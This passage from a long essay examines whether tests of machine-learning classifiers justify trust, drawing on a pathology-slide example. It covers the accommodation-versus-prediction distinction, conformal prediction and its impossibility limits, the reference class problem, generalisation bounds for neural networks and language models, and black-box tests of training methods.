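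The measure of performance was the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen metastatic patch a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Over five training runs with different seeds, the AUC averaged 0.98 on the held-out slides and 0.94 at the second hospital, where its standard deviation was only 0.01.

Pizzochero and Ratti reasonably conclude that the network generalises well, but the share of pairs it ranks in the wrong order rises from 2 to 6 per cent. The AUC also does not measure how well a hospital's cut-off score for calling a patch metastatic works. A cut-off that suits one stain can produce many errors under another, even if the ranking stays good.

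They use the experiment to ask whether such successes are predictions in the philosophy of science sense. A theory *accommodates* evidence if someone built the theory to fit it, and *predicts* the evidence otherwise. Many philosophers think that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly. For example, the observed bending of starlight by the Sun strongly supported general relativity, and would have supported it less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce that result.

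Pizzochero and Ratti dispute that a correct label on an unseen patch is a prediction, although it looks like one by this standard, because training selects a network for the patterns in its training images, not for the individual images. A new patch from the first hospital ideally contains only kinds of patterns already used in training, so they count a correct label on it as accommodation. A patch from the second hospital shares the patterns of metastasis but has its own staining patterns, so a correct label on it is a mixture of accommodation and prediction. A correct label on a patch that shared no patterns with the training images would be luck, because nothing in the training would connect the patch with that label.

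They estimate where an output lies between the two extremes from the network's internal representation of each image, a list of numbers $z(x)$ scaled to length 1. The prediction score of an image is its average distance from the $k$ nearest training images,

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{k\sqrt2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big\lVert z(x)-z(x^{(j)})\big\rVert ,$$

which runs from 0 for accommodation to 1 for prediction. With $k=10$, the median score of correctly labelled patches from the second hospital was 0.11 and the highest was 0.36. Wrongly labelled patches had a median of 0.19. The pattern was similar for a protein model with 650 million parameters, which had to fill in hidden parts of 300 proteins added to a database years after its training. Its correct answers had a median score of 0.17. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most successful outputs are closer to accommodation, and that outputs closer to prediction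 are the likeliest to be wrong.

The first conclusion follows partly from the definition, under which almost no success can count as both pure prediction and more than luck. The score also depends on the network's representation. If the network does not represent some difference between two stains, it will place the new patch close to the old ones, and the score will be low however unusual the patch is. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves treat the score as a stand-in for the patterns, which nobody can inspect directly.

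Their point about evidence does not depend on the score. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining would do just as well on new patches from that hospital, so success there cannot rule out such reliance. Success at the second hospital is evidence that the network uses something the two hospitals share. The hospital with the 30 errors may therefore learn more about what the classifier responds to from a few hundred images from elsewhere than from another 1,000 of its own.

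### Reliability without an explanation

Many philosophers reject the demand for an explanation. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing the output of a computation that nobody can follow in detail, provided that the process usually gives correct results. Evidence that it does includes validation against known answers, checks that the results are robust, a history of successful use and expert judgement. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the standard argument in machine learning that a model's opacity doesn't affect what we can infer from its test errors about new cases from the same source.

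The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing why. London concluded that the same kind of evidence should be enough for a diagnostic program.

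This is a strong reply to anyone who would forbid the hospital to use a classifier just because nobody can explain it. But a trial shows only that a drug works at certain doses in certain patients. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops London's comparison and distinguishes reliability in the original setting from reliability in a new one. A doctor who prescribes a tested drug still has to judge whether her patient is similar enough to those in the trial. A hospital making the corresponding judgement about a classifier needs to know where the training images came from, how the classifier performs on different groups of patients, and what its developers meant it to be used for. These are local facts of the kind that Norton says every induction needs, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

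One of Ratti and Zuchowski's cases shows how a good record can mislead people who lack such facts. A program ranked pneumonia patients by risk of death and put asthmatics in the low-risk group. Asthmatics in the data did have a low risk, because hospitals treated them aggressively. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed treatment could have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

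In the other case, a 2020 study reported that microbial DNA could identify types of cancer with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy. Other researchers showed in 2023 that the result was invalid, because much of the supposed microbial DNA could be human DNA mislabelled in databases. One warning sign was that the program relied on microbes that nobody had found in people, including some from extreme environments. In both cases, knowledge of the subject and the data was enough to expose the problem without analysing the program's inner workings.

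### Whether opening the box helps

Engineers have developed many methods for explaining a finished model, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most affect its output. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together show that the model works as the phenomenon does. Testing reliability means comparing the model's outputs with the outcomes, and testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses information about the structure of the phenomenon.

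One example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, and explanations of their predictions correctly showed that they relied partly on image edges and on the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations displayed the markers in the same way as genuine signs of disease in the lungs, so telling them apart required some knowledge of X-rays.

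A shortcut is harder to catch when it works on all the available data. Suppose radiographers at every available hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on position will give the same answers on all the available images as one that detects the disease, so further testing on such images can't distinguish them. An image of a sick patient in the position usual for healthy ones could, but there are none. Someone has to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and both require a prior idea of what matters. An explanation of the network's predictions can help by suggesting position as the thing to vary.

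Oh and Jin then argue that even a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input could have a quite different internal structure from it, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Building known causes into the model does not answer this objection, since the modeller has then supplied the structure instead of discovering it.

This last case matters to a biologist who hopes to learn from the network how a disease works. Oh and Jin concede to the reliabilists that it does not matter for prediction. A classifier that labels every image correctly is just as useful to the hospital whatever happens inside it. The hospital has more reason to worry about a shortcut such as using the patients' position, which works in every test until some hospital changes its routine.

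## Whether a guarantee on average says anything about the case at hand

Suppose that 50 of the hospital's 1,000 test images show heavily scarred tissue, and that all 30 of the classifier's errors are among them. The classifier is then wrong on 60 per cent of the images of scarred tissue and on none of the others. The interval of 2.0 to 4.3 per cent for its overall error rate is still valid, but a patient with scarred tissue who took it as the chance that her own label is wrong would be far too optimistic.

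The average error rate of prediction sets can also hide differences between groups. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of sets that miss the truth for 10 per cent of men and for no women. If there are as many men as women, the average is 5 per cent, which is not the rate for either group. He also tested prediction sets on a collection of genuine and spam emails, calibrating them to miss the true label 5 per cent of the time. Over eight random splits of the data, they missed it 5.75 per cent of the time on average, with rates of 3.6 per cent for genuine email and 9.1 per cent for spam.

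### Coverage for every value of the features

The patient would like conditional coverage, which means that the set for a new case contains the truth with the stated probability given that case's own features:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for every distribution and almost every } x.$$

The guarantee of split conformal prediction is only marginal, which means that it holds on average over all new cases.

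Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that if every single value of the features has probability zero, a method with conditional coverage for numerical outcomes such as tumour size must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every $x$, which makes it useless. Vovk gave a version for labels, in which the set must contain each possible label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. At 95 per cent, the set for a tissue image must contain "cancerous" and "benign" each at least 95 per cent of the time, so it must contain both at least 90 per cent of the time.

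The reason is that a finite sample cannot rule out unusual behaviour at a value it does not include. Take an image $x$ that has a small probability $p$ of turning up in any one draw. Compare the real world with an imaginary one that differs only in that this image is always benign. In the imaginary world, conditional coverage requires the set for $x$ to contain "benign" with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But the $n$ calibration cases are the same in both worlds unless $x$ is among them, which has a probability of at most $np$. In the real world, therefore,

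$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{benign}\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\alpha-np,$$

and the same argument works for "cancerous". With 1,000 calibration images and an image that has a probability of one in a billion, $np$ is one in a million. The published proofs deal with the case $p=0$ by using a small set of images instead of a single one. For tumour sizes, the imaginary world gives the images in that set sizes from an enormous range, so the intervals must be enormous too.

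The argument fails for a feature value that keeps recurring. If the only feature is the patient's blood group, the hospital can calibrate on earlier patients with the same blood group. The argument also fails if the hospital can assume that similar images have similar outcomes, because images similar to $x$ are then evidence about the outcome for $x$. Lei and Wasserman use smoothness assumptions of this sort to construct prediction sets whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow. Such an assumption is often reasonable, but the guarantee is no longer distribution-free because it depends on a claim about tissue.

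### Coverage for every large subgroup

A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) asked whether a method could guarantee 95 per cent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10 per cent of the population. Their general condition is coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group $G$ whose probability is at least $\delta$.

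One way to achieve this is to demand 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. The sets then miss the truth for at most 0.5 per cent of all patients. Even if all those patients belong to one group containing a tenth of the population, the sets miss at most 5 per cent of that group. In symbols, if the overall probability of a miss is at most $\alpha\delta$, then

$$\alpha\delta\;\ge\;\mathbb{P}(Y\notin C,\;X\in G)\;=\;\mathbb{P}(X\in G)\,\mathbb{P}(Y\notin C\mid X\in G)\;\ge\;\delta\,\mathbb{P}(Y\notin C\mid X\in G),$$

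and dividing by $\delta$ gives the result.

This looks wasteful, but Barber and colleagues proved that essentially nothing does better when single feature values have probability zero. Let $L_P(t)$ be the shortest average length of intervals with marginal coverage $t$ that someone who knew the distribution $P$ could construct. Any method that meets the subgroup requirement has an expected length of at least

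$$\inf_{0\le c\le 1}\;\frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L_P(1-c\alpha\delta).$$

Setting $c=1$ gives the length at 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. Smaller values of $c$ describe methods that use even wider intervals most of the time and an empty set otherwise. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, such mixtures don't reduce the average length, and the intervals must be at least 43 per cent longer than the best ones with 95 per cent marginal coverage. To extend the guarantee to every group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, they must be 78 per cent longer, and split conformal prediction needs at least 1,999 calibration cases to give a finite interval.

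The requirement is so demanding because it applies even to groups chosen to include the patients for whom the method fails. If the sets miss the truth for more than 0.5 per cent of patients, then a group made up of those patients and, if necessary, enough others to reach a tenth of the population has coverage below 95 per cent. This group is defined by outcomes, and the requirement concerns groups defined by features, but if no two patients have exactly the same features, a list of the members' features picks out the same people. Barber and colleagues make this rigorous by replacing the population with a finite list of patients so long that the two cannot be told apart from a much smaller sample.

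### Groups chosen in advance

The hospital can get a separate guarantee for each group of images if it chooses the groups before it looks at the results. Suppose it divides all images into scarred and unscarred tissue and calibrates separately on each. Within each group, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the usual proof applies.

The drawback is that each group has less data. With 50 calibration images of scarred tissue and a target of 95 per cent, the threshold is the 49th smallest score. By the Beta formula for split conformal prediction, the hospital's actual coverage for such images is between 89 and 99.5 per cent for the middle 95 per cent of calibration sets. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases. The prediction sets also become less informative where the classifier is poor. It labels only 40 per cent of the scarred images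 correctly, so more than half of their prediction sets must contain both labels to reach the target.

The groups can also depend on the true label. When Vovk calibrated spam and genuine email separately, the prediction sets left out the true label for 5.1 per cent of each. The share of messages whose set contained both labels rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. A hospital could use this method to limit the share of cancers whose prediction set leaves out "cancerous".

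If the staff had decided beforehand to examine scarred tissue, 30 errors in 50 images would give a 95 per cent interval of 45 to 74 per cent for the error rate in that group. If they noticed the scarring only when they studied the errors, they need new images to estimate the rate, because 1,000 images can be grouped in many ways and some groups will have high error rates by chance.

### Overlapping groups

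A patient belongs to many groups at once, such as people over 70, people with scarred tissue and people whose image came from the new scanner. Calibrating separately for every combination soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, more than the hospital has images.

Barber and colleagues propose calculating a threshold for every group that has enough calibration cases, then giving each patient the largest threshold among her groups. This achieves the required coverage, but the width of the intervals depends on how rich the family of groups is. They measure richness by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of patients within some distance of a given point, and $d$ numbers describe each patient, the dimension is $d+1$, which is only 6 for patients described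 by five numbers. When the dimension is far below $\delta n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, the intervals are nearly as short as the best of their form. When the dimension is more than about twice the number of labelled cases, a slightly stronger version of the requirement again allows nothing better than 99.5 per cent marginal coverage. Groups of similar images described by 3,000 numbers, for example, are too rich for a sample of 1,000.

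Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a less wasteful method. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf 1\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every function } f.$$

They then require this only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it contains a function for each group, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the condition is correct coverage in every group, even if groups overlap. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, a 2026 paper, describes such conditions as a partial way around the impossibility theorem.

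Ordinary conformal prediction uses one threshold for everybody. Gibbs and colleagues let the threshold be a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. They choose the adjustments to minimise a loss that charges $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and $\alpha$ for each unit by which it falls short. At the minimum, a slight change in one group's adjustment brings no gain, which happens when a share of about $\alpha$ of that group's scores lie above their thresholds. The new case takes part in the fit with each possible outcome in turn, and the prediction set keeps the outcomes whose scores do not exceed the fitted threshold. Since the fit treats the new case like all the others, exchangeability gives the guarantee. With $m$ groups and continuous scores,

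$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}\in G\big)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)} .$$

The last term limits how much unnecessary coverage, and hence width, the method can add. With 1,000 calibration cases and five groups that each contain a fifth of the patients, the term is 2.5 percentage points. With 50 groups, one of which contains 5 per cent of patients, the term is about 100 points for that group, so it sets no limit. The hospital would need 100,000 cases to bring it down to 1 point. If there are more adjustments to fit than cases, the method can match every score exactly and returns all possible outcomes.

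In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a similar idea for probability forecasts, called multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group of a chosen family. Among patients over 70 who receive a 30 per cent forecast of cancer, for example, about 30 per cent should have it. An algorithm can start with any forecaster, look for a group and a forecast value where the observed frequency is too far off, correct those forecasts, and repeat. If every correction is at least 5 percentage points and affects at least 1 per cent of patients, each one reduces the average squared error by at least $0.01\times0.05^2$. The error starts no higher than 1, so the process ends after at most 40,000 corrections. The guarantee does not cover groups outside the family.

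### The effect of a treatment on one patient

A patient may also want to know how much a drug will shrink her own tumour. This individual treatment effect is the difference between the tumour's size without the drug and its size with it. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) proved in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that even average coverage can be impossible to guarantee for this effect.

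Research on causes typically makes two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without the drug. The second is that every patient has some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. A method that guarantees 95 per cent marginal coverage under every distribution meeting these assumptions must produce prediction sets of infinite expected length. Larger samples don't solve the problem. Even if the guarantee has to hold only in the limit, the expected length grows without bound as the sample grows.

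Nobody observes the same patient's outcome both with and without the drug. For any effect, even an absurd one such as a shrinkage of 500 millimetres, one can fill in each patient's missing outcome so that the drug has exactly that effect on everyone, without contradicting any record. The invented outcomes may violate the assumption about how patients came to receive the drug. But if some feature varies continuously, no two patients have the same value of it, and one cannot detect the violation from a finite sample. The method must therefore include 500 millimetres with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the same holds for every other number.

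The theorem applies when the probabilities of treatment are unknown and may be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as they might be in ordinary hospital records. In a trial that assigns the drug at random with known probabilities, a method that Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021 gives valid intervals for the outcome with the drug and the outcome without it. Combining the two gives a valid but often very wide interval for the effect. Lei and Candès also offered a shortcut that gives narrower intervals but has no formal guarantee. Tao and colleagues give a simple example in which the shortcut's intervals contain the true effect for about 75 per cent of new patients instead of 90, whatever the sample size.

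### Whether a single case has a true probability

The discussion so far has covered how well a method can estimate or guarantee the probability of an error given a patient's features. Philosophers and statisticians also ask whether a patient has one correct probability at all. Suppose a patient's image shows scarred tissue and comes from the hospital's new scanner. She could consult any row of this table.

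| Group of test images | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Scarred tissue | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| New scanner | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Scarred tissue, new scanner | 8 | 2 | 25% |

This is the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) traces it to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who considered the probability that a man called John Smith, aged 50, would die at 61. Smith belongs to many groups with different death rates. The narrowest group with any data here contains only eight images, and the 95 per cent interval for its error rate runs from 3 to 65 per cent. A group defined by enough details about the patient would contain only her. Its error rate would be either 0 or 100 per cent, but nobody would know which until a pathologist checked.

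The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguished whether a correct reference class exists from how anyone could find it. He argued that nearly every interpretation of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disagrees. It treats probabilities as the predictions of models, so different models may give the same event different probabilities. On this view, the problem arises only for theories in which each event has a single true probability.

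The problem arises in medical practice, where valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, as Stern points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010). He argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the same difficulty in estimating the risk that a woman called Alice will die within twelve months, an event that nobody can repeat to measure its frequency.

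Evidence can still help resolve some of these disagreements. Suppose one method gives thousands of patients a risk of death at least 20 percentage points higher than another method does. The actual death rate among those patients cannot match both methods' average forecasts, so at least one method needs correcting for that group. Repeating this comparison and correction can remove large disagreements over many patients, but not a disagreement over Alice alone.

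Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of understanding a risk stated for one person. One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. A "groupist" takes this figure as the share of women with certain recorded characteristics in common with her who develop the disease, while an "individualist" takes it as a fact about Jolie herself. Dawid finds no entirely satisfactory way to derive an individual risk from group rates, so he also tries treating individual risks as basic and asking what they imply about frequencies in groups. This approach seems to determine the risks almost uniquely, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. He concludes that individual risk remains a deeply problematic concept that people can still put to practical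 use.

If the patient knows only that she is one of next year's patients, and that they are like those in the test, 3 per cent is a sensible probability that her label will be wrong. That stops being sensible once she learns something related to the errors. Suppose an insurer pays £10,000 for every wrong label and charges everyone £300, the expected payment at 3 per cent. The insurer will roughly break even if all patients buy the policy. If only those with scarred tissue buy it, the expected payment rises to £6,000 per policy, because 60 per cent of their labels are wrong.

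Her position is harder once she also knows about the scanner. The 42 scarred images from the old scanner include 28 errors, but their relevance to her image depends on why the classifier fails on scarred tissue. If scars resemble tumours under any scanner, the old errors are highly relevant. If the old scanner blurred the scars, she has little more than the eight images to go on.

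## Whether testing one model shows that the method which produced it works

The hospital's 30 errors all came from one classifier. Suppose the supplier retrains the classifier every month on its latest images and sends the hospital the new version. Each version is a different predictor, and the hospital has tested only the first.

### One predictor and the method behind it

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the risk of one fitted predictor from the average risk of the method that produced it. Write $A$ for the learning method and $S$ for a random training set of $n$ cases, so that $A(S)$ is the predictor. The risk of the method is

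$$R_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S))\big],$$

where the average also covers any random choices in the training.

Suppose the supplier's method usually yields a classifier with an error rate of 3 per cent, but one training set in twenty yields a classifier that does no better than a coin toss. The method's average error rate is then 5.35 per cent. A hospital that tests one delivery has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, but over two years of monthly deliveries it should expect about one useless classifier.

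A hospital that installs one classifier and never changes it can ignore how well its training method performs on average, but a researcher who recommends a new method can't, because other people will run it on their own data. Luo and Barber note that researchers often claim in papers that a method performs well on a problem when they have tested only one model fitted with it.

The hospital can avoid the question by testing every delivery on fresh images before using it, because each delivery is a fixed predictor by then. But at 1,000 images a month, its pathologists would have to label 12,000 a year. A guarantee that covers whatever the method produces would save them that work.

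### Bounds from the training data

The classical way to get such a guarantee uses only the training data. For a single rule chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that its error rate on $n$ training cases falls short of its risk by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Now let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all rules the method could return. The probability that at least one of them looks too good by $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, $|\mathcal F|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

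$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F,$$

where $\hat R_S(f)$ is the training error. Because the bound covers all the rules at once, it covers whichever one the method picks. With 1,000 possible rules, 10,000 training images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, so the supplier could judge each month's classifier from its training error alone.

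Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee and uses it to argue that anyone who wants the training record to be informative has to choose from a sufficiently simple set of rules. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

Neural networks are far from simple in this sense. A network with one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, and the logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires

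$$n\approx\frac{22{,}200{,}000}{2\times 0.1^2}\approx 1.1\text{ billion}$$

training cases. With a million cases the margin is about 333 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100 per cent anyway.

A bound based on the number of rules is needlessly loose when many of them give the same labels, and it fails for infinite sets. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Barber and colleagues used for families of patient groups, avoids both problems. It is the largest number $d$ of points that the rules in a set can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Straight lines in a plane have dimension 3, because they can separate the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but can't separate any four points in all sixteen. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the margin is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. For standard neural networks, though, $d$ grows with the number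 of parameters, so these bounds are usually vacuous too.

### Networks that fit random labels

In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 training photographs in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one. Standard networks still learned to reproduce all the labels. No network can predict random labels on new photographs better than chance, so the true error rate was 90 per cent. One of these network designs, trained on the correct labels, also fitted its training data perfectly but got well over 80 per cent of new photographs right.

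A bound that depends only on the training error, the number of cases and the set of possible rules has the same value in both experiments, because all three are the same. It must be at least 90 per cent for the random labels, so it must be at least 90 per cent for the correct ones too. A useful bound must also depend on something else, such as which rule the training found.

Even if training on real data reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the set, restricting the bound to that part does not always help, as Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019. In one of their examples, two classes lie on concentric spheres in a space of many dimensions, and a trained network separates them with few errors on new points. Moving each training point to the other sphere and changing its label to match gives a sample as typical as the original, but the network gets nearly all the moved points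 wrong. A bound that holds for every rule the method returns on every typical sample must allow for this mismatch between the network's error on the moved points and its low risk, so the bound is vacuous. The result applies to uniform bounds of this kind in particular learning problems, and does not rule out other kinds of bound.

### Bounds for predictors that compress well

The margin need not be the same for every rule. Before seeing the data, the analyst can give each rule $f$ a weight $P(f)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the bound for $f$ fail with probability $\delta P(f)$. The total probability of failure is still at most $\delta$, and the bound becomes

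$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

Equal weights give the earlier formula. It is more useful to give weight $2^{-b}$ to a rule that takes $b$ bits to write in a code fixed beforehand. If a network with a million parameters can be compressed to 1,000 bits, its margin with 100,000 training cases is about 6 percentage points.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a predictor that picks a rule at random from some distribution $Q$ each time it answers. Roughly, they replace $\ln(1/P(f))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$, which measures how far training has moved the predictor from the initial weights. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a computer to search for a $Q$ that made this bound small. For small networks that sort handwritten digits into two groups,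 they obtained upper limits on the error rate of roughly 16 to 22 per cent. These limits were no longer vacuous, but they were loose, since the measured error rate was 3 to 4 per cent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that the guarantee applied only to the randomised networks.

Language models raised a further problem. The words in a document depend on each other, so early bounds counted each document as one case. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous results in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by training a small number of values that determined the changes to all the weights. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, the compression this required severely damaged the models' performance. *Unlocking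 Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counted tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and so had far more cases. That made a non-vacuous bound possible for the much larger LLaMA 2, but only for a copy stored at two bits per parameter.

Finzi and colleagues improved the token bounds and estimated their values for a typical model with 20 training tokens per parameter. They measure loss in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among 45. The bound is informative because guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of nearly 11 nats. They also argue that the bound tightens as models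 grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and larger models degrade less when stored at low precision. But the bound applies only to a smoothed and compressed copy of the model, and only to new continuations of passages already in the training data, so it doesn't cover a new question from a user.

Other recent bounds are much closer to the loss from guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper limit of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2, a small model. The measured loss is 7.37 bits, and guessing gives a loss of 15.62. With less calibration data the limit rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

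Bounds are easier to obtain when one starts from a finished model and changes little. The simplest change is to search for a better instruction, or prompt, without changing the model's weights. There are about $e^{216}$ prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the finite-class margin is 33 points with 1,000 cases and 10 points with 10,000. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gets useful bounds from fewer cases by giving some prompts more weight than others.

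Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the strongest result for a current language model in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. Their bound depends on the size of the final change to the model, not on how they found it. They therefore trained a "teacher" without restriction, trained a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and then rounded each number to one of five values. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy, and its changes were on average nearly 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the model before fine-tuning.

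A supplier who retrained every month with this method could issue a new bound with each model. Each bound would still hold only for problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. The original model must also not have been influenced by those problems, which is hard to verify because many of them came from public collections. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed enough without losing accuracy. If 4,096 problems can be set aside for a test, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2 points without any compression.

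### Testing the method by running it

If the supplier's method is too complicated for these bounds, the hospital might test it empirically. Suppose the hospital cannot read the training program but can run it as often as it likes, on real, resampled or invented data, and inspect every classifier it produces. Luo and Barber call a test done under these conditions a black-box test. The standard example is cross-validation, which averages errors over several splits of the data.

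The hospital wants to certify that the method's average risk is below some level $\tau$. It accepts a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, meaning that a method with an average risk of $\tau$ or more should be certified with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the method and the data source. The test's power is the probability that it certifies a method whose average risk is below $\tau$.

A construction that Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, used for a related problem shows why this power is limited. Take a good method $A$ with average risk $R<\tau$. Invent a second method $A'$ that behaves exactly like $A$ unless one particular image $x^*$ is in its training set, in which case it returns the worst possible predictor, with risk $R_{\max}$. Now change the data source slightly, so that each draw has a small probability $c$ of being $x^*$. A training set of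 $n$ images lacks $x^*$ with probability $q=(1-c)^n$, so the average risk of $A'$ is about $qR+(1-q)R_{\max}$. This equals $\tau$ if we choose $c$ so that

$$q=\frac{R_{\max}-\tau}{R_{\max}-R}.$$

The hospital has $N$ labelled images, and with probability $(1-c)^N=q^{N/n}$ none of them is $x^*$. In that case $A'$ looks exactly like $A$, however often the hospital runs it, because there are infinitely many possible images and nothing suggests trying that one. The hospital may certify $A'$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so

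$$\text{power}\times q^{N/n}\le\alpha,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \text{power}\;\le\;\alpha\left(\frac{R_{\max}-R}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

This is Luo and Barber's theorem, apart from a small correction that vanishes as $N$ grows. The limit depends on the ratio of the available data to the size of one training set. The table shows the limit for $\tau=10$ per cent, $\alpha=5$ per cent and $R_{\max}=100$ per cent.

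| Available data, in training sets ($N/n$) | Highest possible power if the method's average error rate is 3% | Highest possible power if it is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 14% |
| 20 | 22% | 41% |
| 30 | 47% | no limit |
| 40 | no limit | no limit |

If the supplier trains on 20,000 images, the hospital needs at least 37 times as many labelled images, or 740,000, to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying a method whose average error rate is 3 per cent. The hospital could instead certify the method for smaller training sets, but classifiers trained on those sets would probably be less accurate than the ones it receives.

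In Luo and Barber's example, $N=n+1$, the labels are 0 and 1 equally often, and some rule could predict them perfectly. The tester wants to show only that the method beats guessing. She can train on $n$ cases and test the result on the remaining one. Guessing would get that case right half the time, so to keep her false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, she can certify the method only one in ten times that the answer is correct. A perfect method therefore has a 10 per cent chance of passing, twice the false-alarm rate, and no test can do much better.

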